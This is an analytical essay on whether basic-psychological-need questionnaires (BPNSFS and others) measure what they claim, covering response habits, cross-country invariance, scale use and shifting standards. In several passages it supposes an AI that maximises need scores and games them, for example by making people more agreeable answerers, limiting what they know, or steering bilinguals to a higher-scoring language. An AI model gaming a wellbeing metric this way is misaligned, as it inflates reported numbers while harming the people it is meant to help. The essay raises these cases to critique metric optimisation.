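They conclude that autonomy satisfaction and autonomy frustration are distinct because a leader's satisfaction in 2018 predicts her satisfaction in 2019 (0.70) better than it predicts her frustration in 2019 (0.51). If frustration were only satisfaction in reverse, satisfaction in 2018 should predict both equally well.

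This doesn't follow if people's response habits last. In the model with T and H, suppose the habit makes up about a sixth of what each subscale reliably measures and the need makes up the rest. If the need correlates 0.73 with itself a year later and the habit 0.57, the model gives the same correlations as the table: 0.66, 0.70 and 0.51. The match is no evidence for the habit, because three adjustable numbers can be chosen to fit three results. But it does show that a single need running from frustration to satisfaction could produce the pattern if people also have a lasting response habit.

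The lower half of the table is harder to explain by a habit of agreeing with any statement. That habit would affect all three needs, and in the model it reduces the correlation between a satisfaction score and a frustration score by the same amount whether the two scores concern the same need or different ones. Between different needs, the reduction is about 0.09, from 0.42 to 0.33. The habit should therefore lower the correlation between satisfaction and frustration of the same need from 1 to about 0.91, but the observed figure is 0.66. This rough calculation uses averages and assumes that the habit affects every statement equally, but it suggests that most of the separation comes from something particular to each need. That could be a real difference between satisfaction and frustration, or a narrower difference in what the two sets of four statements happen to be about.

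### What the 64 workplace variables add

If satisfaction and frustration are separate, they should be related to different parts of a person's life. Marsh and colleagues tested this with 64 other variables from the survey, including workload, support from colleagues, burnout and job satisfaction. They predicted that favourable variables would be more strongly related to satisfaction and unfavourable ones to frustration, and counted 60 of 63 predictions as correct.

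The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a prediction succeeds however small the difference between the two correlations. Support from a supervisor correlates at 0.22 with satisfaction and −0.22 with frustration, which counts as a success because ties are scored as favouring satisfaction. Average correlations are often close in size too. Positive outcomes such as job satisfaction correlate on average at 0.51 with total satisfaction and −0.48 with total frustration. A wording effect could also produce part of the pattern, since people who readily agree with statements about frustration may also readily agree with statements about stress.

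Some individual results are more convincing. Stress from workload correlates at 0.55 with autonomy frustration but only −0.35 with autonomy satisfaction, a difference in size of 0.20. For competence and relatedness, the differences are only 0.05 and 0.06. A general habit of agreeing with statements should have widened all three differences by similar amounts. Hours worked per week are better evidence still, because people report them as a number rather than by agreeing with a statement. Leaders who work longer hours report more pressure (a correlation of 0.20 with autonomy frustration) but hardly any less choice (−0.06 with autonomy satisfaction).

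The wording of the statements may explain this. Two of the four autonomy frustration statements are about feeling pressured to do too many things and about days that feel like a chain of obligations, while the autonomy satisfaction statements are about choice, interest and self-expression. A busy principal can honestly agree with both sets. The satisfaction and frustration scores therefore contain separate information about autonomy, but part of the frustration score may reflect overload rather than frustration.

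No analysis of Marsh and colleagues' data can rule out a lasting way of answering as the source of the six factors. The study uses a multitrait–multimethod design, in which researchers measure several characteristics by several methods, such as a person's own ratings and those of colleagues. A result that appears with every method is unlikely to be an artifact of one of them. But the two "methods" here are two points in time, about a year apart, at which the same people gave their own answers to the same 24 statements. Repeating the questionnaire can rule out a passing mood as the source of the factors, but a lasting way of answering would affect both waves. Marsh and colleagues call time a relatively "weak" method and recommend adding reports from other people and behavioural evidence such as absence and turnover.

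### A principal who scores 4 on both

Suppose a school principal scores 4 out of 5 on both autonomy satisfaction and autonomy frustration, and an AI is responsible for improving her working life.

Her job may both satisfy and frustrate her. She chooses her staff, has redesigned the timetable and believes in what the school is doing, but she spends her evenings on government forms. The AI should then take over the forms and leave the decisions to her. Taking over the decisions too might relieve some pressure, but it would also remove what she values about the job.

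She may instead have a habit of agreeing, and without it she would have answered 3 to both sets of statements. In that case, her autonomy is middling and the forms may not bother her much, so the AI has little reason to reorganise her evenings and should find out more before it changes anything.

Both explanations fit her two scores, but her other answers may help distinguish them. Habit is more likely if she also gives a 4 both to feeling capable and to feeling like a failure, while a mixed life is more likely if those competence scores are 4 and 1. The AI could also ask what she did last week and which parts of it she would drop. The habit seems to have been weak among the Australian leaders, so a mixed life may be the better first guess for somebody like her, though it may be a worse guess for other groups.

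### One total, a difference score or six scores

Researchers don't agree on which scores to use. *Satisfied and Secured* (2025) averages all 24 answers into one number because the scores for the three needs were closely correlated (0.73 to 0.81). *The Role of Videogame Micro-Transactions* uses separate scores for satisfaction and frustration.

A single total and a difference score sound like alternatives, but they are equivalent. Reversing the frustration answers turns a frustration score F into 6 − F, and the total is the average of this and the satisfaction score S:

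total = (S + 6 − F)/2 = 3 + (S − F)/2

The total ranks people in the same order as the difference S − F. The principal has a total of 3 and a difference of 0. So does a man who scores 1 on both satisfaction and frustration because he feels neither choice nor pressure in anything he does. An AI that maximised either the total or the difference would treat the two lives as equally good.

If Payne and Schimmack are right, this is desirable. The habit of agreeing raises S and F by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves the person's position on the line. By contrast, an AI that maximised satisfaction alone could gain by making people more inclined to agree with statements. One that minimised frustration alone could bring the principal's 4 down to a 3 by persuading her to answer more carefully, without changing anything about her week. Including both scores cancels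 the habit only if they have equal weight. If satisfaction counts double, the AI maximises 2S − F and again gains when people become more inclined to agree.

If satisfaction and frustration are separate, the difference score loses information. In the school leaders' results, how much it loses depends on the outcome. Marsh and colleagues report correlations for an overall contrast between satisfaction and frustration, which is in effect a difference score. Its average correlation with positive outcomes is 0.53, slightly higher than that of satisfaction alone (0.51). Its correlation with job demands is slightly weaker than that of frustration alone (0.35 against 0.38, ignoring signs), and its correlation with stress from workload is much weaker than that of autonomy frustration (0.39 against 0.55). An AI with only the difference score could estimate fairly well how content a principal was,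 but it would be less likely to detect that she was overworked.

Six separate scores would make the overwork easier to see, but the AI's response would depend on how they were weighted. Equal weights would bring back the difference score, which lets the principal's satisfaction offset her evenings of paperwork. Unequal weights, or a minimum for each score, would give the AI more reason to deal with the paperwork, but it could also gain from changes in how she answers the questionnaire.

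## Surveys across countries and whether the scores can be compared

An AI that looked after all of humanity would have to decide whom to help first, and it might start with the countries that have the lowest need scores. But scores can be low for reasons other than unmet needs. For example, a translator may have chosen a stronger word for "capable", so fewer people agree with a statement that uses it. Scores from different countries are comparable only if the scale has measurement invariance, meaning that it relates to what it measures in the same way in each country.

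### Intercepts, loadings and true levels

Factor analysis breaks a person's answer to a statement into parts:

score = intercept + loading × true level + error

The true level is how satisfied or frustrated the person feels in that need. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the true level rises by one. The intercept is a fixed number of points added to the answer whatever the true level is, and it depends on things such as the translation and people's habits in answering questionnaires. The error is everything else that affects the answer, and it averages out over many people.

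Psychologists test for three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

- *Configural invariance* means that the same statements belong to the same factors in every country. The scale then has the same structure everywhere, but its numbers may not be comparable.
- *Metric invariance* means that the loadings are equal as well. A given rise in the true level then raises the answers by the same amount everywhere, so researchers can compare correlations, such as how closely need satisfaction goes with life satisfaction in each country.
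- *Scalar invariance* means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then can researchers compare average scores.

Suppose that people in countries A and B have the same true level of 4 and that the loading is 0.8 in both, but the intercept is 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B. The average score is 0.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.7 in A and 0.9 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.1 in B. An AI that helped the lowest scorers first would favour A, even though people there are no worse off. It would keep favouring A until the true level there reached 4.5, which would bring A's average score up to 4.1.

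An AI that maximised the sum of everyone's scores would not make this mistake, since the intercept adds the same number of points whatever the AI does. But unequal loadings would mislead it. If the loading were 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, the same improvement in people's lives would add twice as many points in A, so the AI would concentrate its efforts there. It could also exploit unequal intercepts if it could move people from one group to the other, for example by getting bilingual people to answer in the language with the higher intercept.

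Tests of scalar invariance can also miss a tendency for people in one country to choose higher answers to every statement, because researchers have to infer true levels from the answers. If every statement had an intercept 0.4 higher in B than in A, the answers would look exactly as they would if people in B had a true level of 4.5 and the intercepts were equal. The scale would pass, because the test detects only statements that are out of line with the others.

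### How the need scales perform

To test for metric invariance, researchers fit one model in which the loadings may differ between countries and another in which they must be equal, then check whether the second fits clearly worse. They then do the same with the intercepts. Chen and colleagues used this method when they built the BPNSFS. Later tests appear in *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version of the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction-Frustration* (Zayed, Omara and colleagues, 2021), *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe* (Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues, 2022) and *Basic psychological needs satisfaction* (Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues, 2025).

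| Study | Countries | People | Questionnaire | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | United States, China, Belgium, Peru | 1,051 students | BPNSFS | Metric |
| Zayed and colleagues | Oman, Saudi Arabia, Palestine, Qatar, Jordan | 1,082 students | BPNSFS in Arabic | Scalar by their account, but even metric is doubtful |
| Martela and colleagues | 27 in Europe | 48,550 residents aged 15 or over | Nine questions about satisfaction | Roughly metric, not scalar |
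| Grubbs and colleagues | 32, in 22 languages | 76,597 adults | BPNSFS | "Partial-to-strong" |

Chen and colleagues established metric invariance after dropping the four statements that worked differently in China, Peru or Belgium. They didn't establish scalar invariance, so their study doesn't justify comparing the countries' averages.

| Average | United States | China | Peru | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
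| Autonomy satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.42 | 4.24 | 3.92 |
| Autonomy frustration (1 to 5) | 2.62 | 2.80 | 2.01 | 2.21 |
| Depressive symptoms (1 to 4) | 2.28 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 2.21 |

The Chinese students report the most frustration on all three needs but fewer depressive symptoms than the Americans and Belgians, even though students with more need frustration also tend to report more depressive symptoms. Perhaps something other than the three needs explains why depression differs between these groups, or perhaps at least one of the scales is not comparable across them. An AI would help the students in Beijing first if it went by need scores, but those in the American Midwest first if it went by depressive symptoms.

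Zayed and colleagues conclude that their Arabic version has scalar invariance, and they compare the five countries' averages on that basis. Their own figures don't support the conclusion about invariance. By their standard, the CFI should fall by less than 0.01 at each step. When they required equal loadings, it fell by 0.022, from 0.917 to 0.895. The new value is also below 0.90, their minimum for an acceptable model. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by only another 0.006, but that comparison started from a model that had already failed. Zayed and colleagues relied instead on the RMSEA, which stayed within its limit. They list the change in CFI as a limitation and recommend a replication.

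Some autonomy statements also seem to work poorly in Arabic. "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" has a loading of 0.35, compared with 0.72 in Chen and colleagues' study. Autonomy satisfaction therefore accounts for 12% (0.35²) of the variation in the Arab students' answers to this statement, compared with 52% (0.72²) in the original study. Few of the autonomy statements come this close to asking about control, so the scale may be even less sensitive to a loss of control in these countries. Correlations between the subscales also differ by country. The correlation between competence satisfaction and competence frustration ranges from −0.26 in Qatar to +0.18 in Jordan, where students who felt more capable were slightly more likely to report feeling like failures.

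Martela and colleagues had much better samples, from the European Social Survey of 2012–2013, which draws people at random from each country's population. They found that the loadings were roughly similar across the 27 countries but the intercepts were not, so they used a technique called alignment. Alignment finds the set of national averages that leaves the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible overall. If eight questions put one country slightly above another and a ninth puts it far below, the method treats the ninth question as working differently there. This is sensible if most questions work the same way across countries, but it cannot detect a shift that affects all of them equally. It also makes only the adjusted scores comparable, not the raw ones.

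The European survey's questions are weaker than its samples. They cover satisfaction but not frustration, and only two are about autonomy: whether people make time for what they really want to do, and "Are you free to decide how to live your life?" The alpha for these two is 0.36, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.22 between them. The alphas for competence and relatedness are 0.47 and 0.54. But some of the relatedness questions are about facts rather than feelings, such as how often people meet friends and how many people they can confide in, so if people answer honestly, an AI could not raise their scores on these questions just by making them feel closer to others.

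The study by Grubbs and colleagues is the broadest test of the BPNSFS itself, and they regard their results as support for using the scale worldwide. They report that its six factors have "partial-to-strong" invariance across countries, languages, genders and sexual orientations. Strong invariance is the same as scalar invariance. Partial invariance means that most loadings or intercepts are equal across groups but some are not, and that researchers allow for the exceptions in their model.

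Partial invariance can be enough for a researcher who estimates averages with such a model, but not for an AI that averages the raw answers, because that average still includes the statements that work differently in some countries. If one of the four statements in a subscale has an intercept 0.4 higher in one country, that country's subscale score is 0.1 too high. An AI maximising the scores might also focus on a statement with an unusually high loading in one country, because making people there feel better about that one thing would be an easy way to raise their scores.

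### The cultural objection to autonomy

Some psychologists doubt that autonomy is a universal need. They think it is good for middle-class Europeans and Americans because their societies prize it, while people in much of Asia benefit more from harmonious relationships. Chen and colleagues discuss a 1999 study by Oishi and others, which found that people's satisfaction with themselves and their autonomy predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualist countries than in collectivist ones. If the doubters are right, an AI that maximised autonomy everywhere would impose a Western ideal on people who might be better off without it.

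Self-determination theorists reply that critics such as Markus and Schwartz treat autonomy as independence, whereas the theory defines it as volition. Chen and colleagues cite studies of adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece that separately measured whether they made decisions independently of their parents and how willingly they did so. The two were distinguishable, and willingness was more closely related to well-being. Chen and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist societies may feel autonomous when they follow the advice of people who matter to them, while people in individualist societies feel autonomous when they decide for themselves.

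This is a good reply, though it narrows what the theory claims is universal. It defends the theory against the charge of Western bias but makes the autonomy score less useful as a safeguard against an AI that takes control, since people may willingly go along with such an AI.

The averages in Chen and colleagues' study also suggest that a country's individualism is a poor guide to how autonomous its people feel, and they don't fit a simple contrast between Western and non-Western countries. Peru scores 16 and China 20 on a widely used index of individualism, compared with 91 for the United States, yet the Peruvian students reported the most autonomy satisfaction and the Chinese students the least. The caution about comparing averages applies here too.

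A more direct test is whether need satisfaction is linked to well-being equally strongly in different cultures. This requires only metric invariance, unlike a comparison of averages. Chen and colleagues found that students with more autonomy satisfaction reported greater life satisfaction, even with the other two needs held constant (a standardised coefficient of 0.42). The links between needs and well-being did not differ significantly between the four countries, but they tested this on half of their sample, about 130 students per country. If the true correlation were 0.50 in one country and 0.35 in another, comparing two samples this small would fail to detect the difference about two times in three.

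Martela and colleagues, with almost a hundred times as many people, did find that the links between need satisfaction and well-being differed between countries. A model that required the links to be equal fit much worse than one that let them vary. But the differences were small, and in all 27 countries people with greater need satisfaction reported more happiness, life satisfaction and meaning, and fewer symptoms of depression. The same was true for each need separately. This is strong evidence, at least within Europe, against the idea that only a few societies benefit from feeling autonomous. Europe is more varied than people often assume, but it doesn't include the Asian societies that the critics have in mind.

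The European data are less informative about whether autonomy matters more than relatedness in some countries and less in others, which is closer to what the critics claim. Testing this requires putting all three needs into the same model. When Martela and colleagues let the links in such a model vary by country, their software could not find a solution. When they forced the links to be equal, it found one, but the fit was poor. They advise considerable caution in interpreting the results. An AI that gave the three needs the same weights in every country would therefore be relying on an assumption that these data don't establish.

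The same kind of support may also work differently in different countries. Behzadnia, Niemiec and van den Bogaard (2026), in *Development and validation of the self-supportive and self-thwarting styles*, compared 269 Iranian and 255 American students. Need satisfaction was more closely linked to the students' own efforts in Iran and to support from other people in the United States. This was the opposite of what the researchers had suggested, which was that people's own efforts to meet their needs might matter more in an individualist country. An AI that used a country's individualism to decide how best to help people there could easily choose the wrong approach.

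### People who don't want the needs met

Perhaps autonomy benefits only people who value it, whatever culture they live in. If so, autonomy satisfaction should be more strongly linked to well-being among people who value autonomy more. Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern, called an interaction, in two ways.

In Chen and colleagues' first study, 683 adolescents in Belgium and China rated how important each need was to them. The interactions between these ratings and need satisfaction were close to zero: 0.01 for autonomy, 0.05 for relatedness and −0.02 for competence. In the study of students in four countries, participants rated how much they would like more of each need in their lives. The interactions were again small (0.07, −0.04 and 0.01), and none was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that people who don't value or desire the needs benefit as much as anybody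 else from having them satisfied.

The first study is weak evidence for this because it included few people who didn't value the needs. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average importance of autonomy was 4.54 in Belgium and 4.38 in China. The measures were also unreliable in the Chinese sample, with an alpha of 0.47 for autonomy satisfaction and 0.41 for the importance of autonomy, so the study could easily have missed a real interaction.

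The ratings of desire have a different problem because people mostly want what they lack. Students with less autonomy satisfaction had a greater desire for autonomy (a correlation of −0.34). *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements* (2009) reports three studies, one of them an experiment, in which feeling deprived of a need aroused a desire for it. A student who doesn't want more autonomy may therefore already have plenty, so it is no surprise that she seems to benefit from it.

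Neither study reveals much about people who have little autonomy and are content with that, such as a nun who has taken a vow of obedience. A defender of the theory could say that she chose her vow and so is autonomous. But if she scored low and still didn't want more autonomy, an AI that maximised her score would give it to her anyway, and these tests provide little reason to think that would do her good.

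### Who the surveys leave out

Chen and colleagues studied students at universities in cities, and Zayed and colleagues also studied university students. Grubbs and colleagues used data from the International Sex Survey, whose participants responded to advertisements and filled in an anonymous online questionnaire. This excluded people without internet access, and people who volunteer for a survey about sex may be unusual in other ways. The European Social Survey avoids these problems by choosing people at random, but it covers only private households, which leaves out prisoners, residents of care homes and people who sleep on the streets, many of whom have unusually little control over their lives.

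Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues summarise a study of poor migrant workers in China and students living in unsafe surroundings in South Africa. In both groups, people with greater need satisfaction reported greater well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their sense of security, and the link was no weaker among those who felt unsafe. *The Role of Intrinsic Motivation and the Satisfaction of Basic Psychological Needs* reports that intrinsic motivation predicted school attendance even under extreme adversity. Attendance is a useful outcome because it is a behaviour rather than a questionnaire answer.

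Need scales may stop working outside the populations they were written for. Sayanagi, Randriamanana and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Motivation Scale in Rural Madagascar*, tried to measure farmers' motivation for an agricultural training programme. They read the questions aloud because many farmers could not read. In their first four studies, the farmers' answers hardly varied. The fifth version worked slightly better. It asked how often the farmers had certain thoughts, instead of how far they agreed with statements about themselves.

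Sayanagi, Aikawa and colleagues then used this approach to measure the needs of small farmers in Palestine and Malawi. *Basic Psychological Needs and Outcomes of an SDT-Based Training Program* describes a 2022 pilot study in which 33 Palestinian and 13 Malawian farmers answered 24 questions modelled on the BPNSFS. The farmers belonged to a training scheme based on self-determination theory, and its officials helped those who could not read to answer. Of the six subscales, only relatedness satisfaction had an acceptable alpha (0.73), and satisfaction and frustration of the same need were barely related.

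The researchers also interviewed the farmers, and the interviews didn't match the scores. The Palestinians scored higher on autonomy satisfaction than the Malawians (3.41 against 2.85 out of 4), although many of them owned no land and could not fully decide what to grow. Others were farming at a loss because they feared that Israel would confiscate their fields if they stopped. The Malawians all said that the training had greatly improved their lives, and some showed the interviewers their improved homes, but their competence scores were no higher than the Palestinians'. Sayanagi and colleagues suspect that comparing the two countries' scores may be meaningless.

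The pilot had too few participants to establish how well need scales work among poor farmers. Its results are still a warning, because an AI that relied on the autonomy scores would have helped the Malawians before the Palestinians who could not choose their crops. Even these farmers live in societies much larger than the smallest ones. They sell crops and deal with government officials, and the Malawians in the pilot averaged more than nine years of school. None of the large surveys set out to sample hunter-gatherers or nomadic herders.

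### Whether the needs are part of human nature

According to self-determination theory, the three needs evolved and are part of human nature. If so, need satisfaction should correlate with well-being in every society, and so far it has wherever researchers have used a workable scale. A country where people who felt autonomous were no better off would have refuted the theory, but researchers have found none in these surveys.

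But a universal pattern may have causes other than evolution. Nearly everyone in these surveys has been to school, where teachers tell pupils what to do, grade their abilities and put them in groups that can exclude them. Most live in societies with wages, employers and governments. People who grow up with such institutions might come to care about autonomy, competence and relatedness for similar reasons in Lima and in Helsinki. Data from small-scale societies are therefore important to the argument, and the lack of them is a serious gap.

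Part of the pattern may also come from the questionnaires. The European survey measures competence partly by whether people feel accomplishment from what they do, and it measures meaning in life with a single question about whether what they do is valuable and worthwhile. Answers to such similar questions would probably be correlated in any country. A cheerful person may also give favourable answers to questions about both needs and happiness.

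Surveys taken at a single time cannot show whether need satisfaction or happiness comes first. Martela and colleagues acknowledge that happier people may find it easier to make friends and may feel more capable. They calculate that need satisfaction accounts for 83% of the link between household income and happiness, but warn that the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. An AI that ignored this warning might try to satisfy poor people's needs directly without raising their incomes.

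The experiment in which deprivation aroused desire is more relevant to evolution, because an evolved need ought to motivate people to meet it, as hunger does. However, deprivation can also arouse desire for things people have learned to want. A smoker who has run out of cigarettes wants one badly, even though people didn't evolve to need tobacco.

The surveys therefore support a more modest claim than the theory's. Across very different countries, among people who can read and answer questionnaires, those who feel autonomous, competent and connected to others tend to say their lives are going well. This makes the needs a reasonable first guess about what would benefit a stranger, but it does not justify an AI in treating the needs as fixed by evolution and overruling a person who says she wants something else.

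## Studies of error and bias in people's reports about themselves

People can misreport their lives in surveys without lying. Some mistakes, such as misreading a statement or answering just after a row with a spouse, largely cancel out in a large survey. If they typically move an answer up or down by one point, they move the average of 10,000 answers by only about 0.01. Other errors push many people's answers in the same direction, and a larger survey does not remove them. If an AI is maximising the scores, it also matters whether it could make the error bigger.

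### Agreeing and making a good impression

The effect of a habit of agreeing with statements depends on the questionnaire. *The relationship between physical exercise and suicidal ideation in college students* uses a nine-statement need scale with only positive statements, so someone who gives the top answer throughout gets the highest possible score for all three needs. The same person would score 3 out of 5 on the combined BPNSFS index that *Web-Based Formal Versus Informal Mindfulness Programs for University Students* uses, because reversing the frustration answers cancels the effect of always agreeing.

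The nine-statement scale had an alpha of 0.90, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.50 between statements, including those about different needs. This may be because lives that satisfy one need tend to satisfy the others, or because a habit of agreeing raises all nine answers. Because all the statements are positive, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

Reversing half the answers creates a different problem for people who are comfortable with contradiction, an outlook psychologists call dialecticism. A student may sincerely agree both that she is capable and that she has serious doubts about her abilities, which moves her combined score towards the middle. Church, Katigbak and colleagues (2013), in *Need Satisfaction and Well-Being*, studied eight cultures and found that dialecticism, together with how far people see themselves as independent of others, helped to explain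 cultural differences in the scores. An AI that helped the lowest scorers first might therefore be responding to a way of thinking rather than to unmet needs.

People also give answers that make them look good, sometimes to impress whoever reads them and sometimes because they believe them. The competence statements are prone to this because most people would like to be capable. The nearest evidence comes from research on self-enhancement, the tendency to describe oneself too favourably. Heine and Hamamura (2007) pooled 91 comparisons and found that Westerners self-enhance more than East Asians, by 0.84 standard deviations on average. If both groups follow a bell curve, the average Westerner self-enhances more than about 80% of East Asians do. The difference appeared with every method except comparisons of implicit self-esteem, which researchers infer from measures such as reaction times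 rather than by asking. This is a good reason to distrust a gap in competence scores between, say, American and Chinese students, although the figure can't be used to correct need scores.

The wish to please also depends on who is asking. In the pilot study of Palestinian and Malawian farmers, officials of the training scheme helped illiterate farmers answer the questions, and some farmers may have been reluctant to disappoint the officials. People might likewise be reluctant to disappoint an AI that arranged their lives and then asked how free they felt.

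### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

People who rate how capable they feel have to compare themselves with somebody, usually people nearby. Suppose everybody starts from the middle answer, 3, and adds the difference between their own skill and the local average. More skilled people will still score higher than their less skilled neighbours, but a country where skill averages 4 will have the same average score, 3, as a country where it averages 6.

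Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect. Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but questionnaire averages did not show this difference. When Heine and colleagues changed the group that people compared themselves with, the expected differences grew. They also found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds in the same country than between people in different countries, which makes sense if people in the same country share a standard.

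Asking friends and colleagues instead may not help, because they probably use the local standard too. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* compared countries' average conscientiousness with behavioural and demographic signs of it. Neither self-ratings nor peer ratings tracked these signs, although people's impressions of national character did.

*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* questions the effect, describing it as under-examined, and tests its premise on two large international surveys. The evidence from Heine and colleagues also concerns traits and attitudes rather than needs, and some statements about needs depend less on comparison. For example, people can tell that a group has excluded them without knowing how often this happens to others. Feelings of competence depend more on comparison. If an AI taught everybody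 to play better chess, how competent they felt might change little, but it would rise if the AI surrounded each player with weaker opponents, human or artificial.

### People who use the same numbers differently

Two people with the same standard may still use a scale differently, because one avoids extreme answers and the other doesn't. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measure such habits with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everybody. According to The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of working papers, the method describes each person by a "shifter", where she centres her scale, and a "stretcher", how widely she spreads her answers.

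Suppose Ann and Bea rate the brightness of two grey squares. Ann answers 2 and 4, and Bea answers 3 and 4, so Bea's ratings equal 2 plus half of Ann's. If Bea then rates her autonomy at 3.5, Ann would have rated the same autonomy at 3. This correction works only if Bea uses the scale the same way for her life as for grey squares.

Benjamin and colleagues found that about 3,350 online workers differed substantially in how they used response scales. These differences correlated with demographic characteristics, so they don't cancel out when researchers compare groups. The economist Caspar Kaiser, in his review for The Unjournal, praises the method but asks for more diverse and reliable samples.

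Some people simplify a scale by using only a few of its points. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education strongly predicts who does this, and that this simplifying helps to explain why more education seems to bring people little or no extra life satisfaction, or even to reduce it, once researchers adjust for income. An AI that took the answers at face value might conclude that schooling does people no good.

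Anchoring vignettes are an older correction. Respondents rate a fictional person as well as themselves, and researchers attribute differences in the fictional person's ratings to differences in scale use. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) used vignettes in Qatar to study economic well-being and political efficacy, which is people's sense that they have a say in politics. Scale use varied between social groups, and ignoring this led to misleading conclusions. But Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, points out that the method assumes people judge the fictional person and themselves on the same scale. They may instead interpret the vignette in light of their own circumstances.

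Autonomy raises a further difficulty. Suppose the vignette is about a woman whose parents chose her job and who is glad they did. An American who rates her autonomy at 2 and a Chinese respondent who rates it at 4 may disagree about what autonomy is, but the correction would treat their disagreement as a difference in how they use numbers.

### Standards that move

People may also change how they use a scale as their circumstances change. Ukrainians reported about the same average life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, although Russia had invaded in the meantime. Life satisfaction around the world also changed surprisingly little in 2020, when more than half of humanity was under lockdown. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) discusses two explanations for such results. People may adapt, so that their feelings recover, or they may rescale, feeling worse but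 grading their lives less strictly. Both produce the same answers, and Prati and Senik write that no study has definitively separated them.

Prati and Senik estimate rescaling by asking people how satisfied they used to be. Suppose a woman rated her life 7 in 2018, rates it 7 now, and says today that 2018 was a 9. If her memory is good, her scale has changed and her life has got worse. After this correction, the Ukrainian figures show a substantial loss. But the correction relies on memory, and the years before a war may look better in hindsight than they felt at the time. Prati and Senik allow for errors of memory, but Harrison notes that their long-run results depend on those errors staying the same over time.

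Harrison's own method does not rely on people's memories. He used about 650,000 observations from Germany between 1991 and 2022 to measure how much reported life satisfaction changed after five events: bereavement, unemployment, separation, finding a partner and moving in together. The average effect fell by about 35% over that period. If these events matter as much to people as they used to, one point on the scale now stands for about 1.5 times as much happiness as before (1/0.65). This would happen if people's idea of the best possible life had improved and they had stretched the scale to fit it. But the events may also have become less important, for example because being single or unemployed is easier than it was, although Harrison allows for age and for how common each event is.

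Both studies measured life satisfaction rather than needs, but need scores could shift in the same way. A woman who gains more choice may come to expect more and keep giving the same answer. An AI maximising her score would then gain little by giving her more choice, and it could raise the score by limiting what she knows about other people's lives. Philosophers have a similar worry about people who adapt their wishes to oppression, but here only her use of the scale has to change.

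### When one person answers both questionnaires

Most evidence that psychological needs matter comes from people who report both how well their needs are met and their well-being. Any habit in how people answer that affects both reports will create a correlation between them.

Suppose each questionnaire has a loading of 0.8 on what it measures and 0.4 on a shared habit, such as a cheerful way of answering. If the true correlation between need satisfaction and well-being is 0.3, the observed correlation is

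0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.19 + 0.16 = 0.35

Nearly half of the observed correlation of 0.35 comes from the habit. Yet 0.35 is only slightly too high, because measurement error in the questionnaires also lowers the observed correlation. With these loadings, researchers would overstate any true correlation below 0.44 and understate any above it. The main danger is therefore mistaking a weak link for a moderate one. If the true correlation were zero, researchers would still observe 0.16. In a sample as large as Martela and colleagues' 48,550 Europeans, that would be about 35 times the standard error.

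Some correlations in need research are small enough for this to matter. *The effectiveness of health-related quality of life (HRQOL) model* quotes results for the Japanese BPNSFS. The table lists them beside the true correlations that the same invented loadings would imply.

| Need | Satisfaction and vitality | Implied true value | Frustration and depression | Implied true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
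| Autonomy | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Relatedness | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Competence | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The link between autonomy and vitality almost disappears, while the one between competence and vitality hardly changes. But if the habit's loadings were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the true correlation between autonomy and vitality would be 0.23, so the conclusion depends on the size of the loadings, which can't be determined from the correlations alone.

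Researchers can remove part of the shared error by controlling for personality. Church and colleagues controlled for the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits that includes proneness to negative emotion. Need satisfaction still helped to predict well-being in most of the eight cultures, which suggests that the link is not due only to some people answering more cheerfully or gloomily than others.

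Evidence from other people and from later behaviour would be better still, and for happiness there is a fair amount. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) cites studies in which friends, relatives and spouses also rated happy people as happy, and in which happy people smiled more in company and were less likely to kill themselves. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) cites evidence that people who report less satisfaction with a job or a home are more likely to leave it later. These studies make it hard to believe that self-reports are mostly noise. But they don't validate the autonomy score, because even a spouse who can tell that someone is miserable may not know whether that person acts willingly.

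Brain scans are not fully independent of self-reports. Frey and Stutzer point out that researchers originally calibrated physiological measures of happiness against self-reports. A brain measure of autonomy would also depend on self-reports if researchers developed it by looking for brain activity that accompanies high scores on autonomy questionnaires.

### Whether averages of ordered answers can rank groups

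Even if everybody were honest and used the same standard, averages could still mislead, because they treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, while the answers only establish an order. Suppose everybody in one town gives a 3 for their sense of choice and freedom, while in another town half give a 2 and half a 5. The second town has the higher average, 3.5. But if the answers 1 to 5 stand for felt freedom of 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, the first town averages 4 and the second still averages 3.5.

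Economists often try to avoid this by assuming that a continuous level of happiness, h, lies behind the answers and follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose h has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in group A, and a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in group B. Group A looks happier. But the data fit equally well if a person's happiness is really eʰ, since this leaves everybody in the same order. If m is the mean of h and s its standard deviation, then

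mean of eʰ = e^(m + s²/2)

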